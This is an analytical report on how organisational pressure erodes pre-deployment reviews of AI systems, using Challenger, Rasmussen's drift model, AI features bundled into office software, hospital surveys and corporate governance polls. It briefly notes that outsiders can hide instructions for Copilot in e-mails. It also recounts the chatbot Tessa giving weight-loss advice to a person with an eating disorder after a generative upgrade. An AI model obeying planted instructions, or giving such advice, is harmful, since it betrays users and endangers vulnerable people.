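Lowering the risk tier can save even more time. Suppose a low-tier system gets 8 hours of testing and a high-tier one gets 40. If the risk officer moves five of the twelve monthly requests to the low tier, the average review drops below 27 hours. The team can then meet its turnaround and still give each high-tier system the full 40 hours. This is good management if the five systems are low-risk. If they aren't, an auditor would suspect a problem only by comparing the share of low-tier systems from year to year.

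Exceptions often begin with a real emergency. After a storm, the insurer might let handlers use the assistant for 60 days before the security team has tested it. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly lets banks use a model early for an urgent business need. On day 60, the insurer has to either renew the exception, which takes a signature, or run the test, which takes 40 hours and may find problems. Since nothing has visibly gone wrong, the renewal is easy to justify. After a few renewals, the people who remember why the exception had an end date may have changed jobs.

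Managers can also ask the reviewer to prove that a system is unsafe, even though the rule requires the department to show that it is safe. This matters most after a short test. If the analysts try only ten translated claims and see one error, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. That range is too wide to show that the assistant is safe or unsafe, so the insurer would test more claims under the original rule but release the assistant under the reversed one.

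Reviewers may also keep quiet about problems. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared punishment. At one company they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defect would be discovered first. These engineers were hiding faults in their own work, so an independent reviewer might be franker. But a reviewer who expects managers to overrule a finding can word it so that they don't need to, for example by describing a 14% error rate as "an area for monitoring".

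Eventually, staff may complete the paperwork for a review but do little of the checking. One company that Repenning and Sterman studied introduced a new development process, with formal reviews at each stage, while demanding 50% more output within two years. Engineers cut corners and pretended to follow the process. At the insurer, a tester could copy last month's report, change the name of the system and run two or three quick attacks.

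### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that commercial pressure moves whole organisations toward accidents in small steps. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured work as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than staff will accept, and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and staff save effort to avoid overload, and both push the work toward the safety boundary. Because people vary how they do a job from day to day, they keep finding cheaper and easier ways to do it, and those that cause no trouble can become routine.

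The drift is hard to notice in a company with several layers of checks, because weakening one layer usually has no visible effect. Suppose three independent checks each miss 20% of the assistant's faulty letters, so that 0.8% reach customers. If every team trusts the other two and relaxes until its own check misses 40%, then 6.4% reach customers, eight times as many as before.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and the ship's equipment. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the business, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that preventing the crew's final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident until somebody made another mistake.

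If Rasmussen is right, the insurer's reviews should get shorter gradually, in several departments at once, without anyone ordering it. Complaints could stay flat until a busy week exposed the weaker checks. A larger safety margin might not last, because people adapt to it and use it up. Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work only while someone kept promoting them, and preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it.

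*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, so the mechanism works as Rasmussen described, at least in a model. It is unclear how common the drift is, because Rasmussen reasoned backward from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Companies that drift for years without an accident, or that notice and correct themselves, don't appear in court reports.

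### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault back to tests in 1977. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights damaged the rings, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

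NASA did several of the things an overloaded insurer might do. In 1980 it put the joint in a risk class for parts with a backup, although it stated in the same document that nobody could verify the backup seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. The joint kept that milder class for two years. In 1985, after worse damage, the booster project manager imposed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, and that several inches of readiness paperwork did not mention the O-ring problem.

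On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers questioned the advice, and Thiokol's management reversed it. The company later explained that its engineers could not prove a colder launch was unsafe. They had no flight data for such cold, and that lack of data could equally have been a reason to wait.

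The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger for ten years. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book of the same name, she saw a normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a rule because earlier ones caused no visible harm. She rejected the popular story that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this normalisation happened with the O-rings. The shuttle kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

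Vaughan thought that pressure played some part. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes her as writing that compromises between cost, schedule and safety were "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short note for people who work on patient safety, lists two further causes from her book. Knowledge stayed inside separate groups, and people explained away results they did not want.

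The testimony of Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, fits her account quite well. He told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, meaning conditions within the data the engineers had. So even he had accepted some damage to the rings, and he objected when the forecast went beyond past experience.

The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe returns in a row.

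The commission thought managers would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. Vaughan's account makes this less certain, because the managers who did know about the damage had come to accept it.

At the insurer, normalisation would raise the error limit that people apply in practice. Suppose the rule allows an error rate of 5%, but the head of claims releases one tool at 6% and no complaints arrive. A later tool at 7% then seems only slightly worse than one that worked. Everyone might honestly call it safe, so asking them would not reveal the problem. Somebody would have to compare the limit in use with the original 5%.

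NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after pieces of foam had repeatedly struck shuttles during launch. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, presents Vaughan's view that past decisions and poor communication between layers of management had again produced a disaster. The official investigation reached a similar conclusion, but Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter of its report, so Columbia is not an independent test of her theory.

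### The capability trap

Pressure can also make a review team look more productive while it is getting worse. Repenning and Sterman divide a team's time between doing the work and improving its ability to do it. A team that falls behind can catch up quickly by no longer spending time on improvement, and for a while its output doesn't suffer, because tools and skills take time to decay.

The insurer's security team might have another 80 hours a month for updating its list of attacks, repairing test tools and training new testers. When requests rise to 12 a month, it moves those hours to reviews and completes all 12 at 40 hours each. If ageing tools then make each review 5% longer every month, after four months the team completes fewer than the 10 it managed at the start, and it has no hours left for repairing the tools.

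Managers can easily draw the wrong lesson when pressure raises output at first. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, pressure on a team yields the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week. Two come from cutting breaks and other idle time, and the other four come from training and improvement work that staff have quietly dropped. A manager who can't see the difference concludes that people had been slacking by six hours, three times the true figure. When output later falls, the manager applies more pressure because it worked before.

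*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) bases its theory on 64 interviews about two projects in one division of a US carmaker. The same executive led both. One cut the average time to manufacture a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The other, meant to speed up product development, missed most of its goals, and engineers complained that they had to learn new tools while doing their normal work. Two projects, described mostly from memory, are thin support for a general theory. The researchers also reported the same pattern in almost every other organisation they studied, but by then they were looking for it.

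### Would another reviewer help?

These accounts can all be partly right, but they suggest different results if the insurer hires one more tester. The queue arithmetic implies that the tester's 160 hours a month would restore 40-hour reviews at 12 requests a month. Rasmussen's model suggests that departments would soon use up the extra hours by sending more systems or asking for faster answers. If the limit had already moved as Vaughan described, the new tester would learn the relaxed limit as normal. Repenning and Sterman would want some of the hours spent on better tools, even if the team cleared fewer systems for a few months.

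The company that He and colleagues studied had 50% more reviewers by the end, but their load still doubled. This fits the queue arithmetic, and perhaps Rasmussen's theory too. Quality measures stayed stable, but that doesn't help much in choosing between the theories, because drift and the capability trap both allow for a long period in which nothing seems wrong. The measures could also have stayed stable because the company had been reviewing more than it needed to.

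### Ethics review at four AI developers

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can't do much if nobody has to act on the findings. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines this problem at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which develop AI and compete to release it. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that a company formally keeps in place but that has little effect on its decisions.

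Frimpong describes five ways this can happen. Ethics staff lose the power to take a concern to someone who can change the decision. Faster development leaves less time for discussion and safety checks. Commercial goals take priority. Responsibility is scattered across engineering, legal, policy and other departments. A company can also publicise its ethical principles without giving the people responsible for them any authority. The loss of time resembles the insurer's queue, but more testers would not fix the other four problems. If the head of claims promised the savings and is also the only person who can act on a finding, a 40-hour review may achieve no more than a 22-hour one.

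Frimpong's evidence is suggestive at best. It includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and prominent safety researchers leaving OpenAI. But the study relies on public documents and press reports, which one person coded, and includes no interviews. Frimpong also chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes, so the study has no companies without these features for comparison. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted it as an example of the risk, so it is hard to see what would have counted against the theory.

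An insurer might do better than these four, since it isn't racing to build the most capable model and a regulator may ask to see its files. But it might also do worse, since it is less likely to have an ethics team whose resignations would make the news.

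## How do AI features added to existing software escape review?

A security team's review queue contains only the systems that somebody has submitted. A company may never submit a bundled feature, which is an AI function that a vendor adds to software the company already uses, so the security team may not know that the feature needs review. The software may have passed a security check years ago, before it had any AI.

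### Why an update does not start a review

Companies usually tie their reviews to a purchase or a project, because both need somebody's approval. When the insurer bought its claims assistant, purchasing staff could delay signing the contract until the claims manager had filled in the intake form.

Suppose instead that the vendor of the insurer's existing claims software adds a drafting function in a routine update. Purchasing staff have nothing to sign because the insurer approved the software contract in 2021, and nobody plans a project because the update installs itself overnight. The function can open every claim file through the software's existing access, so nobody asks the security team for permission. If the vendor has switched it on, handlers can draft refusals with it the next morning.

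The default setting determines who has to act. If an AI function is off by default, a manager who wants it has to ask, and the risk officer can reply with an intake form. If it is on, someone with doubts has to notice it, work out what it does and find the switch, so the burden of proof shifts to them without anyone having to argue that it should.

Companies have a sensible reason for not reviewing every update. If the insurer uses 200 software products and each gains two AI functions a year, about 33 arrive every month. Testing each for 40 hours would take more than 1,300 hours a month, and the security team has 400. Spending two hours on each would take only about 67 hours, but the company would first have to notice all 33 functions.

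Companies seem to take more care when they have to buy the AI separately. *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that NHS England tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 30,000 staff before extending it to 505,000. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells tools for managing Microsoft's office software, so it benefits from that fear. Still, these organisations had to decide whether to adopt Copilot, which may not happen when an update adds AI to software they already use.

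### Thirty days to decline a new AI provider

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. A company that pays for it has probably reviewed it once. In the winter of 2025–26, Microsoft changed which AI companies could process its customers' documents.

According to itelio's *Coming Soon*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, Copilot had offered some models from the AI company Anthropic since September 2025, but only to customers that opted in and accepted Anthropic's own terms. On 8 December, Microsoft added a new switch to the administrators' settings page. The switch was on by default for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the UK. It took effect on 7 January 2026, although Microsoft expected some customers to wait until the end of February for the full set of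 features.

Customers therefore had 30 days, including Christmas and New Year, to notice the switch and decide. The insurer gives a vendor three weeks to answer its questionnaire, which would have left nine days for everything else. But a new model inside an already approved assistant may not need a full review. The privacy officer could check where documents now go, and the analysts could rerun their fixed set of old claims.

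The privacy officer would have had something to check, because Anthropic had become a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf. Customers no longer had to accept a second company's terms, since Microsoft's own data protection terms now covered Anthropic. But Microsoft excluded Anthropic's models from its EU Data Boundary, a commitment about keeping European customers' data in Europe. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) gives this as the likely reason the switch was off by default there.

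Only a global administrator, a senior role in a company's IT department, could turn the switch off. Until late April 2026, that administrator had to choose one setting for the whole company, as Microsoft explained when it introduced control by user group. The insurer therefore could not have tried the new models with ten handlers first. But it could have switched them off, carried out its checks and switched them on again, losing only some features in the meantime, if the administrator had read the notice and told the privacy officer.

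Microsoft then turned Anthropic's models on by default for part of Copilot in Europe. CloudScout's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) dates the notice to 3 April. According to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, customers who changed nothing would get the models in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May. A separate setting controlled this, and it was on by default even where the main switch was off. Administrators who had been content with the main switch in January now had to find another one. Microsoft stated on its page about the setting that documents would still leave the EU Data Boundary.

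On 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that a rollout in Word would start in mid-May, with the models off by default in Europe and on elsewhere. In the notice's list of compliance questions, Microsoft answered "Yes" to whether the change altered how it processed existing customer data and to whether it brought in third-party software. Either answer would start a review at a company whose rules covered changes as well as purchases. Microsoft advised customers in general to tell their security and compliance teams, but it suggested reviewing governance and privacy requirements only to European customers who planned to turn the models on. In a similar notice, which the technology site PUPUWEB copied, Microsoft told administrators "No action is required" but recommended reviewing internal guidance.

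### Why vendors bundle and customers accept

A vendor might prefer bundling AI with its software to selling it separately because many companies have balked at add-on prices for AI. In January 2025, Google added its Gemini assistant to the business and enterprise plans of its office software, Google Workspace. It stopped selling Gemini as an add-on and raised the price of the plans. Constellation Research's *Google Workspace drops Gemini add-on charge, raises business, enterprise plan prices* (2025) reports that a customer on one plan who had paid $32 per user per month with the add-on would now pay $14, which was $2 more than the plan had cost without Gemini.

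Those prices imply that the plan alone had cost $12 and the add-on $20. If a share *s* of users would have bought the add-on, Google's average monthly revenue per user would be $(12 + 20*s*) without bundling and $14 with it. Bundling brings in more revenue whenever *s* is below 10%. This ignores the cost of running Gemini for many more users and the loss of any customers who leave over the higher price. On this calculation, a vendor can earn more by bundling a feature that most customers would not have bought. CRN's *Google Workspace Gemini AI Price Changes* puts the price rise for business plans at 17% to 22%.

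The customer also has reasons to accept the feature. It already pays for it, and turning it off may save nothing. In January 2025, Google's support staff could not tell Search Engine Journal whether customers who opted out would still pay the higher price. They also said administrators of business accounts had to contact support to see the switches for Gemini. Later guidance from Google lists several features that administrators can turn off, including note-taking in meetings.

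A company mandate to use AI makes it even easier to accept AI features added to existing software. A department head with a usage target can meet it by having staff use a feature in software they already have open, with no new contract or training. The feature may also keep staff from pasting files into an unapproved chatbot.

### A chatbot that changed after its test

Researchers built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Tessa could give only answers the researchers had written in advance. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* describes a 2021 paper on more than 700 volunteers, in which Tessa appeared to reduce eating disorders, at least in the short term.

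In 2022, Cass, which ran the chatbot Tessa for NEDA for free, upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, allowing Tessa to write its own answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the line and make more use of Tessa. In May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving her screenshots.

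The two organisations disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody told NEDA about this one. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an earlier bad answer from the generative feature in 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

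Rauws and the psychologist who had helped lead the original team disagreed about which version of Tessa had caused one of the problems. In October 2022, NEDA passed on a complaint that Tessa was telling people to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this advice came from Tessa's pre-written text, but the psychologist denied that the team had written it.

The study of 700 volunteers was a much better test than most deployers could run, but it tested a different product. NEDA could have asked Tessa the same twenty questions every month, including one about losing weight. This would probably have revealed the change, regardless of what the contract allowed.

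### Access that the company already gave

Google and Microsoft both say their assistants show employees only what those employees could already open. Google (2025) adds that a customer's existing security controls apply to Gemini automatically. This protects customers, since an assistant with its own access to everything would be much worse.

But a company may have given its employees far more access than it intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that she is about to lose her job. Microsoft itself calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Typical causes are sites that the whole company can open and group permissions that nobody has reviewed for years.

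Before the insurer added the assistant, a claims handler might have had access to the personnel folder without ever finding it. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on this kind of friction to deter curious people, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". Zenity sells protection against the problem, so Bargury has an interest in describing it as serious, but his reasoning holds for any fast search tool. In its old security check, the insurer may have judged the permissions safe enough for people who searched by hand, and nobody has reconsidered that judgement.

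Outsiders can also hide instructions for the assistant in an e-mail. In August 2026, Microsoft was previewing a setting that stops Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted e-mails. Asböck (2026) notes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that the setting is off by default. So a company that never opened its settings could have a new AI provider switched on without this protection.

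The same problem can arise between products from different vendors. The sales software company Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites to find potential customers. Drift held OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a password, so that it could pass on those people's details. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

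From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

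Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues had found that the thieves had also read e-mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the tokens covered hundreds of services, including Slack and Microsoft's cloud. Customers could follow the advice quickly only if they knew everything they had connected to their chatbot.

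No AI error caused this breach, and thieves could have stolen tokens from an ordinary calendar program. Customers had also connected Drift to their systems themselves, and some may have reviewed it carefully. The breach is therefore evidence mainly about standing access, which a bundled feature inherits. Such access is also hard to monitor. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, said such attacks often go unnoticed because the intruder does only what a legitimate user could do.

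### A safeguard from the same vendor

Even a company that sets up its controls properly depends on the vendor to make them work. Microsoft lets customers label an e-mail as confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using these e-mails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A week later, Microsoft was distributing a fix.

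The harm may have been small, because Copilot was summarising users' own drafts and sent mail. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* notes that customers had configured their labels and rules correctly, and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

The safeguard was also a recent addition. Microsoft (2025) announced the rule for e-mails in June 2025 and planned its general release for August. The rule covered only messages sent since the start of that year. Customers therefore relied on one company for the assistant, the limit on what it could read, and the repair when that limit failed.

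Office365ITPros asked how Microsoft tests its software, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items. It also asked whether the fault had always existed or a later change had introduced it. If a later change introduced it, even a thorough review by a customer before first use would have missed it, and only repeating the test after the change would have found it.

### The European Parliament turns features off

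In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled AI features on the work devices of its members and their staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants among the disabled features. The IT department had found that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself, and it was still working out how much data the providers received. Until that was clear, "it is considered safer to keep such features disabled", according to an e-mail that Politico saw. *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* reproduces Politico's report.

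The European Parliament had seen no actual harm when it disabled AI functions on lawmakers' devices, according to the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026). It reversed the default by treating an unanswered question about the data as a reason to wait. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary.

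The Parliament has no competitors, so its IT department could act on precaution alone. An insurer would find that harder. At a company with an AI mandate, an administrator who turned off everyone's writing assistant would soon have to explain the drop in usage. The Parliament also gave up whatever time the features would have saved, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

### What US hospitals test

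The best measurements of how often companies check bundled features come from US hospitals, many of which use predictive models that came with their electronic records software. A typical model scores patients' risk of falling, returning to hospital or developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to report testing than those that used them to predict inpatients' risks. The researchers suggested that hospitals may wrongly think administrative models carry less risk (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals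 are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

Federal researchers have since published two years of figures from the same survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) separates hospitals that had tested all or most of their models from those that had tested only some or a few. The table shows the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models on local data.

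| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Records software from the market leader | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Records software from other vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

The 2023 figures are close to the 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias that Nong and colleagues reported, so those two percentages probably leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models. With those hospitals included, 82% tested at least one model for accuracy in 2024 and 74% tested at least one for bias. Only about 3% reported testing none for accuracy, and about 5% none for bias. The remaining 15% and 21% did not know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

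Testing became more common overall between 2023 and 2024, but not at independent hospitals. This fits the idea that reviews depend on having staff to do them. Hospitals that used the market leader's records software tested much more than others and were also more likely to get their models from their records vendor, so some bundled models do get tested. The market leader's customers may be larger and richer, which would explain part of the difference in testing.

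The survey doesn't show how many bundled models went into use without being reviewed first. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated, but not whether they did so before or after doctors started using them. The figures also combine models from records vendors with models that hospitals bought elsewhere or built themselves. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and those that do little testing may have been less willing to answer.

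*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. Of the hospitals that used AI to write discharge summaries for patients, 67% relied entirely on tools from their records vendor. The study did not measure local testing, so it is unclear whether hospitals check these summaries as often as they check risk scores.

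### Can the vendor do the testing?

An independent hospital might be right to leave much of this work to its vendor. A large vendor employs more security specialists than the hospital could hire, learns of faults from thousands of customers and can fix them for everyone at once. Google says that Gemini for Workspace has passed several outside security and privacy certifications, including ISO 42001. These certifications mainly cover procedures, but a small hospital could hardly do even that much checking by itself.

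Small deployers also have too few cases to measure accuracy well. Suppose a hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis a year and wants a model that catches 80% of them. A model that catches only 60% on average has a one-in-four chance of catching at least 14 of the 20, which would look acceptable. A vendor that pooled the records of 100 such hospitals would have 2,000 cases and could easily tell a 60% model from an 80% one.

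The pooled average could still hide a poor result at one hospital. Vendors also do not always run or publish such a test. Epic, the market leader in records software, built a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it without any published critical evaluation. *Bending the patient safety curve* attributes this to the convenience of a model that came with the records software. When one health system tested the model on its own patients, the model missed 1,709 people whose sepsis the hospital had identified.

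*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model scored 0.63 in outside testing, far below what Epic had advertised. A score of 0.63 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the model gives the one with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This is one model from one vendor, and people hear about the failures of bundled features much more often than the successes. Most of Microsoft's and Google's updates probably cause no trouble, and a small company would waste its time repeating all of their tests. The vendor can test how well the model resists hidden instructions, whether it leaks one customer's data to another, and how often it is wrong across many sites. The insurer still has to check its own permissions and how carefully its handlers read the drafts.

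Some local checks are simple enough for any company to run. Office365ITPros sent a confidential e-mail about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Microsoft had already repaired the fault by then, and Copilot refused to disclose the contents. An administrator who ran the same test in mid-January would probably have found the fault in a few minutes.

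## What do surveys of companies show, and how far can they be trusted?

US hospitals have told federal researchers what share of their predictive models they tested. In most other industries, the main evidence on pre-deployment review comes from opinion surveys, and security vendors or consulting firms pay for many of them. In some surveys, most respondents describe companies that put speed ahead of checks, but in others most say they have slowed or stopped AI projects. None of the surveys below measured how long a review took.

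### Speed first at large technology companies

The accounting and consulting firm EY commissioned an online survey of 500 US leaders in the technology industry between 30 January and 17 February 2026. All were directors or more senior, at organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 85% said their organisation prioritised speed to market and managed regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved in real use (EY, 2026). The other 15% said theirs prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment".

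The two answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no middle option. The insurer checks its claims assistant carefully but not exhaustively, so its chief risk officer would probably have had to choose speed. If EY had offered a third option, such as "full checks for high-risk systems and light ones for the rest", many of the 85% might have picked it. The result shows that few large technology companies claim to check everything before launch, which may be sensible.

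Many of these companies probably develop AI as well as deploy it. In the same poll, 97% of respondents called pursuing autonomous AI a high or essential priority. EY defined autonomous AI as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Respondents may therefore have been thinking about products they sell rather than the tools their own staff use.

The executives also reported that 52% of departmental AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. They presumably estimated this share for their own companies, and they would have had to guess the number of unapproved projects because only approved ones are on file. Yet 70% of the executives said their organisation managed AI approvals centrally. If both figures are roughly right, many departments never send their projects to the central team.

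EY also asked who could halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical rules. Half said the AI governance or ethics leaders could do so alone, and 42% said the board or chief executive had to step in or approve. These answers may be the most reliable in the poll, because respondents could look up the rule, but they do not show how often anyone has used the power.

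EY gives a margin of error of four percentage points, which accounts only for chance in who was sampled. The result could also be skewed if leaders who answer online surveys differ from those who don't, or if a third answer option would have changed the responses.

### Nearly half know of a bypass

A later EY survey comes closer to measuring whether companies follow their own review rules. EY (2026) released it on 15 September under a headline about AI outpacing oversight. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises answers from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued at more than $1 billion. Of these, 47% acknowledged that governance had been bypassed at some point to meet a deployment deadline.

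With 202 respondents, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 40% and 54%. The words "at some point" make the figure harder to interpret, because a company that bypassed its rules once counts the same as one that always does. The result is therefore consistent with bypasses being either rare or common. If each company ran 50 AI projects and every project had a 1-in-80 chance of a bypass, 47% of companies would have had at least one. If each company ran only five projects, the chance per project would have to be about 12% to produce the same figure.

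The figure could also be too low. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes the 47% as decision-makers who know that their organisation has bypassed its processes. Some other decision-makers will not have heard about a bypass in another department. In the same survey, 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

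Almost all the companies (98%) had a formal AI governance policy. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 45% had a policy and knew that someone had bypassed governance. So a written policy is poor evidence that a company followed it when a deadline approached.

Neely also reports that 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that these reviews changed deployment decisions. If that is typical, many projects that skipped a review probably had problems too. But companies may choose their most worrying systems for formal review, and a "problem" could be anything from a missing form to a leak of customer data. EY also has an interest in this result, because its assurance practice sells such reviews. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presented the survey for that practice.

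### What "felt pressured" measures

The research firm Sapio surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in Asia-Pacific, North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa for TrendAI, the AI security business of the software company Trend Micro (Trend Micro, *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns (Trend Micro, *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up*, 2026).

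A manager could answer yes because of one impatient e-mail from a colleague, even if the manager then refused to approve the project. The concerns could also be slight. *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the question as covering AI projects that posed "potential security or compliance risks". Almost any AI project poses some potential risk, so the question may cover almost any case in which someone was in a hurry to get a project approved.

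A more useful figure from the same survey is the one in seven who called their concerns "extreme" and said the company had overridden them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. This is the overruled finding that an auditor would look for in the insurer's files. The share is 14% if it means one in seven of all respondents, or just under 10% if it means one in seven of those who had felt pressure. Trend Micro's *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026) gives the Australian figure as 19%. Even 10% would be a lot of companies if the sample is representative, but it is far below the 67% in the headline.

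Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws in software, surveyed 2,350 chief information security officers (CISOs), application security managers and developers in 14 countries. Its *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports an even higher figure for pressure. Intelligent CISO adds that the pressure came "when business deadlines are at stake". The question concerned software in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI reviews.

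The survey question covers requests both to suppress and to delay a report, so a CISO who had faced either could truthfully say yes. Delaying the report of a minor flaw until Monday can be ordinary management, while suppressing the report of a serious one may break the law. When 95% say yes, the answers also can't distinguish companies with heavy pressure from those with hardly any, or show much of an increase next year.

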